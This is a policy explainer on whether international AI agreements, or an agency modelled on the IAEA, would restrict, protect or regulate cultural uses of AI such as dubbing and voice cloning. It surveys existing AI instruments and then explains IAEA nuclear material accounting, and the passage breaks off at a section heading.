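# Could an international AI treaty or an agency modelled on the IAEA cover civilian cultural uses?

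## What would it mean for an AI treaty to cover cultural uses?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would bind states to rules on how they and the companies on their territory may build or use the technology. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed several. Most proposals respond to the fear that the most capable AI systems could help people make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or slip out of human control. Many are modelled on nuclear arms control, particularly the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. The same AI systems also write scripts, dub films, translate minority languages and help restore damaged heritage. An agreement aimed at those dangers could restrict these cultural uses, protect them or leave them alone.

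Writers at a small film studio might draft a screenplay with the help of an AI model, then use the model to translate the dialogue into four languages. The studio might also pay its lead actor for permission to make a synthetic copy of the actor's voice for the dubbed versions. Such uses are not unusual in 2026. Netflix told shareholders in July that 300 of its films and series had used generative AI this year, according to *Ben Affleck Hasn't Said How He Used AI in Animals*, an article on the entertainment site Fortress of Solitude. The article also describes how the makers of the 2024 film The Brutalist used speech software to correct vowels in their actors' Hungarian. *Hollywood actors clash over AI voice clones* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) covers several cases, including a 13-hour audiobook of the Odyssey read by a licensed clone of Michael Caine's voice.

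### The models

The studio's tool is a general-purpose model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. Developers do not fix the uses of such a model when they build it, so a scriptwriter and a fraudster may use the same one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. It loses that label as better models appear, and a year later it may be a cheap option for a studio.

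Developers train a model by feeding it enormous quantities of text, images or sound while an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it) to improve its output. Bengio and colleagues describe a first stage, the most computationally intensive, that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, followed by stages that refine the result. Use, which engineers call inference, happens whenever someone sends the finished model a request. Our studio mostly uses the model, but it might also fine-tune one, which means training a finished model a little further on the studio's own material, such as recordings of the actor.

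Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers like it because it is measurable and developers can estimate it before anyone uses the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the European Union's AI Act, training compute above 10²³ FLOP is a sign that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, regulators presume that the model matches the most advanced ones. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, that is over 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than a studio would use to tune a model on one actor's recordings.

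A count of training compute, though, leaves out the calculation a model does when someone uses it. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from letting models calculate for longer during use, as well as from the later stages of training.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with the hardware can download and run it. The studio, like any other user, could keep a copy on its own machines and work without a subscription or monitoring by the developer. Developers cannot recall weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a model that stays on the developer's servers.

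### How a treaty binds

The rules on treaties come from a treaty that states adopted in 1969. The FCDO's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), the British foreign ministry's edition, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". States use "treaty", "convention", "protocol" and "agreement" without any fixed system, as the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* points out. "AI agreement" can therefore mean any legally binding agreement between states about AI.

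Such an agreement would take time to make. States negotiate a text and adopt it by the consent of all participants or, at an international conference, normally by a two-thirds vote. They then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, as large ones usually do, signing does not yet bind a state to its terms. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes signature as an expression of willingness to continue the process, which also obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state formally agrees to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty. The time between signing and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs.

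Even after a state ratifies a treaty, the treaty must still enter into force, which commonly happens once a set number of states have ratified it. Drafters can add conditions, such as requiring certain states to ratify. For an AI agreement, those might well be the United States and China, and either could then delay the treaty for everyone by not ratifying it.

A treaty in force binds only the states that joined it. They must carry it out in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. An AI treaty would normally bind a film studio only through the law its own government passes to implement it. But a studio in a country that never ratified the treaty could still lose access to its AI model, even with no change in that country's law, because the company that sells the model operates in a country that did ratify.

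A state that accepts most of a treaty can ratify it with a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies particular provisions for that state alone. The Vienna Convention doesn't allow this if the treaty prohibits reservations or if the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A government with a large film industry might want a reservation exempting its studios. If the treaty required labels on AI-generated video, that reservation might be allowed. If the treaty's purpose were to stop anyone from training a model above a certain size, a reservation exempting media companies would probably be invalid.

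Most treaties have a withdrawal clause. Where a treaty has none, a state may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of four months for an agreement that limits AI development, because the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long and parties would not want to be bound by the agreement while an outsider caught up. Four months is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86. Any protection that the agreement gave to cultural uses could also lapse in a departing country after the same four months.

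A voluntary declaration has none of this machinery. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aims without taking on obligations, as they did with the 1992 Rio Declaration. But the title is again no proof, since the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. A document's legal status depends on whether the parties meant to bind themselves, and states can argue about that for years. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report on more than ten years of talks about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. At the end of 2025, the participants still had not settled whether a new instrument should be legally binding.

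### A ban, an agency or a framework

AI agreements could take quite different shapes, and the shape matters for the studio at least as much as the subject.

One way a treaty could cover AI is to ban or limit what the parties may build, own or do, as arms control treaties do. Under Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, the parties would neither develop nor deploy artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They would also prohibit activities that materially advance towards it. Only parties could have some kinds of AI infrastructure and capability, and only under international supervision. Other limits are milder. Finke works with a ceiling on training compute that the parties would raise in steps as conditions for safe development are met. In the talks on autonomous weapons,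 support has grown for prohibiting those that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting all the others.

A safeguards agency, on the model of the IAEA, is an international body whose inspectors check what states declare. A treaty can contain the prohibition, while the agency lets each party find out whether the others are complying. For nuclear material this arrangement leaves room for civilian use, which is much of its appeal to people who want to regulate AI without stopping it.

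A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the details to later protocols or national law. States agreed a convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and added specific obligations in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Two other framework conventions cover fields much closer to film. The Council of Europe opened one on AI for signature in 2024, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls the only binding international treaty on AI. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted the *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* in 2005. States can agree to general duties more easily than to a number, but such duties also leave each government considerable freedom to interpret what it has promised.

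Nothing stops negotiators from combining these: a framework convention could acquire a protocol with a ban in it, and the ban could have inspectors.

### Civilian and cultural

*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes the civilian AI community as people and organisations from business, academia and civil society who research, develop or deploy AI in the civilian domain. That leaves out public broadcasters and national libraries, which are plainly civilian even though they are state bodies. A better definition of civilian use is any use, by a private or public body, outside military and national-security activity.

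"Cultural" is harder to define. The UNESCO convention defines cultural content as the "symbolic meaning, artistic dimension and cultural values" that come from or express cultural identities. Goods and services that convey expressions with this content count as cultural whatever their commercial value, so the studio's film qualifies even though the studio wants to make money. For AI, a workable definition is any use of it to make, perform, translate, preserve, distribute or recommend works, languages and heritage. The definition includes recommendation because software that picks a viewer's next film strongly influences which films find an audience.

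Civilian and cultural uses overlap, but they are not the same. A hospital that uses AI to read scans is a civilian user but not a cultural one. If an army's information branch uses AI to make a video to demoralise the enemy, the use is cultural, because the video has a script, music, performers and symbolic meaning, but it is not civilian. Whether a use is civilian depends on who is acting and for what purpose, while whether it is cultural depends on what they make or pass on. A clause that exempted all cultural uses from an AI agreement would therefore exempt the army's video too, unless the drafters limited it to civilian uses.

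Even then, some cases would be hard to classify. In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election campaign, when parties are supposed to stay silent in the media, an AI-generated recording appeared online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. The clip spread widely and the candidate lost, although Boulanin and colleagues note that its effect on the result is disputed and that nobody has firmly established Russian involvement. The recording imitated a real person's voice, as the studio does when it dubs its actor. Whether making it was a civilian act depends on who made it, and an inspector with only the file could not tell who that was.

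### Restricting, guaranteeing, regulating

People who ask whether an AI agreement would "cover" cultural uses may mean any of three things. An agreement could do one without the others.

An AI treaty could restrict cultural uses along with all others. A ceiling on training compute applies to a model regardless of how customers use it, so it would affect a film studio even if the negotiators never considered film. The size of that effect is uncertain. Finke expects models to keep improving under such a ceiling through better data and algorithms, and a studio that needs decent translation may already have a good enough model. Rules that took existing models off the market or stopped developers from publishing weights would hurt the studio more.

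"Cover" can also mean guarantee. The agreement would then list cultural uses as permitted, and a government could not cite it as a reason to ban dubbing software. Film-makers and minority-language broadcasters would presumably hope for this kind of coverage. But it would help them little if another article made the model that the permitted use depends on unavailable.

The agreement could instead regulate the harms that cultural uses themselves cause, such as training on works without a licence. The studio's writing assistant was trained partly on other people's writing, and those people may have neither agreed to this nor received anything for it. According to the European Commission, the EU already requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content.

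Cloned voices are another cultural use that a treaty could cover. Morgan Freeman's production company uses AI in its films, but he objects to unauthorised copies of his voice (Michelle, 2026, *Morgan Freeman's Production Company Turns To AI After Unauthorized Voice Cloning*). He and his producing partner Lori McCreary want rules on consent and pay (Lake, 2026, *Morgan Freeman says AI should do 'what we actually are dreaming of doing'*). Less famous performers have less bargaining power. Some told the Los Angeles Times that jobs had plummeted and that employers were tricking them into training their own replacements.

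Some rules on this already exist without a treaty. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports on a 2026 deal between the American screen actors' union and the major studios. The deal distinguishes a digital replica, which copies a real performer who has rights to consent and payment, from a synthetic performer, which isn't based on a real person. A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must show that it would add significant value compared with both a human actor and a replica, though the contract doesn't define "significant". Our studio's clone is a replica and its actor has agreed, so a similar international rule would pose little risk to it. But the union's contract covers only union productions, and most freelance voice work in the United States remains unregulated.

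Deceptive images and recordings, such as the Slovak clip, mainly harm their audience, so the consent of the person shown is only part of the problem. The loss of linguistic variety is a separate problem. On evidence up to late 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that general-purpose models perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. A studio choosing its four dubbing languages therefore has good reason to pick ones the model handles well. If thousands of studios do the same, smaller languages get fewer films, though no single studio has wronged anybody. Neither a consent rule nor a ban on deception would prevent this. It would take a duty to support those languages, which a framework convention might contain but an arms-control agreement almost certainly would not.

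## Which international agreements on AI already exist, and what do they leave out?

States have signed two multilateral treaties devoted to AI. One is a Council of Europe convention on human rights, and the other sets up an organisation in Shanghai to help countries develop and use AI. The United Nations General Assembly has also created a scientific panel and an annual conference, which can advise governments but cannot bind them. All of these deal with civilian AI and largely or wholly exclude military AI, the reverse of an arms-control agreement, so a film studio's use of AI falls within their subject matter. None of them limits how capable a model may be.

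### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions (Council of Europe, 2024). The studio's writing assistant and its cloned voice both fit that definition, as does the software that recommends the finished film to viewers. But the convention covers only activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It therefore probably covers cloning an actor's voice without permission, but not correcting a few vowels in a consenting actor's Hungarian.

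The duties fall on governments. Most require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some end, so a state whose laws already achieve that end may not have to change anything. The ends include human dignity and individual autonomy, equality, privacy, and accountability for harm. Article 5 concerns democratic processes, including people's ability to form opinions freely, which would bear on the fake Slovak recording. Article 8 requires adequate rules on transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risk, including rules on identifying AI-generated content. One government might therefore make the studio label its dubbed films while another required labels only on news and political advertising, and both could plausibly claim to comply.

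Article 11, on privacy and personal data, is probably the most useful to the studio's lead actor, because European data-protection law generally treats a recording of an identifiable person's voice as personal data. Article 14 covers remedies for human rights violations. If an AI system could significantly affect those rights, the state must ensure that the relevant information is documented, that affected people get enough of it to contest a decision, and that they can complain to an authority.

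Article 16 is the closest the convention comes to safety regulation. It requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with testing before first use "where appropriate". Parties must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention itself bans nothing, and a government that made the assessment and decided against a ban would have met that requirement.

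### Who falls inside Article 3

Article 3 sets out which activities and actors the convention covers. Public authorities are fully covered, as are private companies acting on their behalf. If a state archive hires a company to restore old newsreels with AI, the convention applies to both. It is less clear whether public broadcasters are covered, because countries differ on whether a broadcaster with editorial independence is a public authority.

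For all other private actors, including most of the film industry and nearly all AI developers, each state can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks those actors create. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the principles to private actors. Ukraine has opted for other measures, without naming any. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. Once the convention binds all three, a studio in Oslo could face rules that a studio in Kyiv does not, and both governments would be complying with the convention.

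Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, thinks the convention's flexible, technology-neutral principles make it more robust, but expects its exemption of most private-sector activity to limit its effect. "Exemption" is slightly too strong, since even Ukraine must do something about private risks. But the convention sets no minimum, so a government that did very little could probably defend its choice. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that readers have to understand the treatment of public and private actors in light of where states negotiated the treaty. The Council of Europe's treaties are mainly about what governments owe to people, and a duty on a software company fits that tradition only if a government imposes it.

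A party need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely, so it does not apply to an army's propaganda video, whatever the video's artistic content.

The convention's exemption for research is the gap that matters most to people worried about frontier models. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A company could train a model far more capable than anything on the market, keep it in-house for research and possibly never come under the convention. Drafters of a treaty against superintelligence would consider that training the dangerous act. *Mapping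 General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out that the convention's risk provisions address AI systems in general, not the capabilities of general-purpose models. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions it studied had negotiated or signed the convention, but none took on a duty aimed at such models by doing so.

The Council of Europe's AI convention hardly mentions culture. The word "cultural" occurs only in the preamble, once in a passage about equal participation in public life and once in the title of another treaty. No article deals with copyright, performers' pay or minority languages. The accompanying *Explanatory Report* (2024) states that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI, which include much of what writers and actors are angry about. Article 4 offers an indirect route to covering culture, because it requires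 AI activities to be consistent with a state's existing human-rights obligations, which for most states include the right to take part in cultural life. The Council of Europe also has non-binding guidelines on AI in culture. The convention's preamble leaves room for further instruments on specific issues, so a protocol on cloned voices is possible.

### How binding is it?

Each party must report on how it has applied the convention to public and private actors, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states that have joined. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend interpretations, consider amendments and help to settle disputes amicably. It has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. Parties that disagree about what the convention means must negotiate or find another peaceful means that both accept.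 An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

Mujib Jimoh has called the convention "expressive hard law". Taken literally, the label describes a treaty that is binding in form but works mainly by stating what its parties value. Much of the convention fits that description. Parties must "seek to" protect democratic processes, and are only "called upon" to set up supervised environments for testing new systems.

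Article 26 of the convention requires every party to have at least one independent mechanism to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources to do the job. If such a body ordered a film studio to stop copying an actor's voice without permission, the actor would have gained more than a statement of values. The convention allows only one reservation, which lets federal states adjust their obligations to the division of power between central and regional government. A government therefore could not use a reservation to exempt its film studios, though the declaration on private actors may serve almost as well.

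The EU's case supports Jimoh's label. A studio in Paris must follow the AI Act with or without the convention, so the EU's ratification gives the studio no obvious new duties. Ratification might make those rules harder to repeal, but this protection is weak because a party can leave the convention on between three and four months' notice. That is slightly less than the four months Finke recommends for a far more demanding agreement.

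It is also premature to call the convention "hard". It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but because the EU is not a member, its ratification counts only towards the five. In October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and no other ratification. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more states had ratified later that month, it could not enter into force until 1 February 2027.

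The signatories of the Council of Europe's convention on AI include fifteen of its member states, among them the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The United States, Canada and Japan have also signed, but China has not. A state that took no part in drafting the convention can join only after it enters into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

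### The Shanghai organisation

China has backed a different treaty, which establishes the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian signatories. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Georgia, which had already signed the European convention, was also among the eight.

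The Council of Europe's convention is no longer the only treaty on AI, but it is the only one of the two with rules on how people build and use the technology. The Shanghai agreement is mostly about the organisation it creates, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to an article-by-article analysis by Konstantinos Magliveras, an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean, Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop and apply human-centred AI that is available to all, widen international cooperation, narrow the gap in access between countries, and address AI's risks collectively.

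Article 3 confines WAICO to the civilian domain and lists its functions, which include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, coordinating national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. This limit applies only to the organisation's own work. It does not forbid member states to build military AI outside the organisation. Nor does it give anyone a right to use AI for civilian purposes, so the film studio could not cite Article 3 against its own government if it banned dubbing software.

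If WAICO helped members build open-weight models, a studio in Laos or Tanzania could still get a translation tool that handles its own language and runs on its own machines. But Magliveras's list of WAICO's purposes and functions does not include culture or language, so this would depend on what the members choose to fund. The agreement also allows companies and individuals to contribute money, provided the members approve the contributions and they do not distort WAICO's purposes. A company that sells AI models could therefore help pay for the body that coordinates technical standards for them.

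WAICO's main organ is a Council of its members, which decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two thirds of all members must attend. With the original 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would pass a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras gives 13, which is less than two thirds.) The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, so WAICO could start with three members and a quorum of two. Magliveras warns that a single vote might be enough in that case. That could happen only if the other member present abstained, assuming that abstentions do not count as votes. An organisation of three would in any case have little claim to coordinate world policy. A member may withdraw on at least one year's notice.

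China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first founding member to approve it, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that there were 38 founding members at the time. Russia's government has since accepted the agreement by decree and, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*, told the foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official record of who has joined.

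That makes two of the three. It is unclear whether a third state has joined and brought the agreement into force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so it may have confused the two.

Magliveras describes no power for WAICO to inspect. The agreement creates a secretariat and a Council that can add subsidiary bodies, but WAICO's listed functions are those of a forum and a development agency. Jianyun Huang's *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), published eight days after the signing, argues for a stronger WAICO that would monitor compliance and set binding standards for high-risk uses. Huang cites the IAEA as a precedent because it has had to both promote and restrain a technology. But Huang notes that the IAEA's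 statute took many years to conclude and that its members often deadlock, and therefore recommends starting with a framework convention and adding stricter protocols as consensus grows.

Magliveras thinks WAICO could in time produce binding rules without a new treaty. That seems optimistic, because Article 3 allows WAICO to "align and coordinate" governance rules, and a state can agree to that without agreeing to be bound by rules that others make.

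### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Almost every state belongs to the United Nations, so it has a wider reach than either treaty. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, set out in *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly can set up bodies and assign tasks to UN staff, but resolutions of this sort do not oblige states to regulate anything.

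The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their main task is to write an annual report that synthesises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The resolution calls for this report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel could describe what voice cloning does to actors' incomes but could not tell governments to require consent. The Panel has no power to demand documents from companies or to examine their models.

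The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and other interested groups that lasts up to two days. It first met in July 2026, and the resolution places the next session in New York in 2027. Its agenda includes the "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications" of AI, as well as open-source software and open models. Culture and language are separate topics on it, unlike in the European convention. A film-makers' association could use the Dialogue to raise the problem of small languages, but the session would end with a non-binding summary by its two co-chairs.

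The Panel and the Dialogue exclude military AI, and negotiators tightened that limit during drafting. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a June draft, stated only that the resolution itself focused on the non-military domain. The July draft extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording in the preamble. Without the change, the Panel could have argued that it was free to study weapons.

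"Non-military" is slightly broader than "civilian". The Panel could probably study how domestic intelligence services use AI, because they are not part of the military, even though national security is outside civilian use. The non-military limit would also be hard to apply to a case like the Slovak recording, where it is uncertain who made it.

Magliveras concludes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding law and adds that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. The second point is more convincing than the first. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. Treaties have grown from similar initiatives. For example, the UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and states adopted a climate convention two years later. But the digital policy review may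 also decide whether the AI Panel and the Dialogue continue.

The existing international text aimed most directly at AI developers is voluntary. In October 2023 the G7 group of large industrial democracies agreed principles and a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima Process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts eleven commitments, covering matters such as deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave and the marking of AI-generated content so that people can trace its origin. Since February 2025, companies have been able to publish reports on their own conduct under a common framework. Although the code is not binding, a court can use these reports as evidence of whether a company took due care.

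In early December 2026, the four instruments compare as follows.

| Instrument | In force? | Whom does it bind? | Does it reach private developers? | Can it inspect? | What it means for the film studio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | No. It had one of five ratifications in October 2026. | States that ratify, and the EU | Through national law, as each party chooses. Most research before release is outside. | No. Parties report to one another and oversee compliance at home. | Perhaps labels on dubbed films and better remedies for performers, once national law provides for them |
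| WAICO agreement | Unclear. It needs three ratifications, and China and Russia have approved it. | Member states, mainly in how they run and fund WAICO | Not directly | Magliveras lists no such power. | Perhaps cheaper or more open tools, but no right to use them |
| Resolution 79/325 | In effect since August 2025 | No state. It directs the UN's own bodies. | No | No | Research on AI's effects and a place to raise complaints |
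| G7 Hiroshima code | In use since 2023, but voluntary | Nobody | Yes, if they volunteer | No. Companies report on themselves. | Its supplier may mark AI-generated material more clearly. |

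## How does the IAEA police nuclear material while letting civilian use continue?

Unlike the bodies set up by existing AI agreements, the IAEA has inspectors. It tracks uranium and plutonium, the essential ingredients of a nuclear weapon, and mostly does not interfere with how people use them.

Civilian and weapons programmes can use the same equipment, so an inspector cannot tell from the machinery alone which purpose the owner intends. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors, and the same machines can raise it to the roughly 90% that bomb designers prefer. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant can extract it for new fuel or for a warhead.

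### Access in return for inspection

Article II of the IAEA's Statute requires the agency to seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. The agency must also ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not further any military purpose. Article III authorizes it to support research, arrange supplies of nuclear material and equipment, train scientists and set safety standards. The agency may also run safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections meant to detect material diverted from peaceful use.

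The IAEA's Statute entered into force in July 1957, more than twelve years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in March 1970. In those years the agency could inspect only what it had supplied or supervised, or what a state asked it to check. A country that built a reactor without the agency's help and did not invite inspectors had no obligation to give the agency access. The Statute's drafters had planned for the agency to work somewhat like a bank, and Article IX lets members place nuclear material at its disposal so that it can pass the material on to countries with approved projects.

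The treaty made inspection compulsory for most countries. Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), forbids parties without nuclear weapons to acquire them. Article III requires those states to accept IAEA safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. Suppliers help enforce these safeguards, because no party may export nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons, even for peaceful purposes, unless the material will be under safeguards.

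The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats states unequally. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) do not have to accept inspections, though all five have voluntarily offered some facilities for inspection. In return, Article VI requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees peaceful use only as a right between states, so a government could bar its own hospitals or museums from using nuclear technology without breaking the treaty.

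The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives, not all military uses, whereas the IAEA Statute refers to "any military purpose". A state without nuclear weapons can therefore take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a submarine. It must tell the agency, promise not to make explosives from the uranium, and agree with the agency on how long the arrangement lasts and what it will report, but it does not need the agency's approval for the submarine itself.

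### What a state declares

Each country that joins the treaty concludes a safeguards agreement with the agency, following the standard pattern in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). The country must send an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agreement does not cover mines or ore-processing plants. The country must also describe each nuclear facility's layout, its purpose and how material moves through it. For a new facility, it must do this before any nuclear material arrives.

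The state keeps records of its nuclear material, and the IAEA audits them. The state divides its facilities into "material balance areas", zones where it can measure everything that enters and leaves. It reports changes in stock every month, and reports again whenever an operator physically counts the material. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must protect commercial secrets. Under the model agreement, it must also avoid hampering the country's economic and technological development.

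The IAEA plans its checks around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. Its 2022 safeguards glossary gives the current values and estimates of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
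| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other separated compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The weights for uranium include only the uranium-235 in it, so in power-station fuel enriched to 4%, a significant quantity is nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium. The times are for a state that already has the necessary plants, has tested its methods and has built the rest of the bomb.

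How quickly the agency has to notice a diversion depends on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. Its traditional goals were to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, used fuel within three months, and low-enriched uranium within a year. Inspectors therefore watch a store of plutonium oxide far more closely than a warehouse of fresh reactor fuel.

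Critics think the significant quantities are too high. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's 8 kg. An analysis published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American think tank, repeats an earlier proposal to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current levels, or 1 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that a limit of 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. Member states would have to pay for them, and Moore considers the agency chronically short of money already, so the 8 kg figure reflects available funding as well as the physics of bombs.

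### A year at a plutonium plant

Suppose a factory makes reactor fuel from plutonium. At the start of the year it holds 200 kg. During the year it receives 1,000 kg and ships out 990 kg, so the books show 210 kg left. The operator then stops work, weighs everything and finds 206 kg. The agency calls the difference "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = 200 + 1,000 − 990 − 206 = 4 kg

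A plant that handles powders and liquids almost never balances exactly, because some material sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. For a plutonium fuel factory, the IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 0.5% (one standard deviation), which is 5 kg on the 1,000 kg that passed through. Four kilograms of missing plutonium is within that range, so it is not alarming by itself.

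A significant quantity, 8 kg, is not far outside the expected measurement error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant of this size that had lost nothing would still appear to be missing 8 kg or more about one year in eighteen. If the agency treated any gap of at least 8 kg as an alarm, it would catch a manager who had taken exactly 8 kg only about half the time, because measurement errors would hide the theft as often as they exaggerated it. A lower alarm level would catch more thieves but also accuse more honest operators. At a reprocessing plant, where the expected uncertainty is 1%, the same throughput would give an error of 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity.

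A patient thief could also take less than a kilogram a month. The agency looks for this by adding up the gaps between recorded and measured amounts over several periods, since random errors tend to cancel out while losses from steady theft accumulate.

An ordinary power reactor is much easier to check. Its fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count, so their count should match the records exactly, and any difference means a mistake or diversion. Someone diverting fuel would more likely replace a real assembly with a dummy, which counting alone would miss.

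### Seals, cameras and dust

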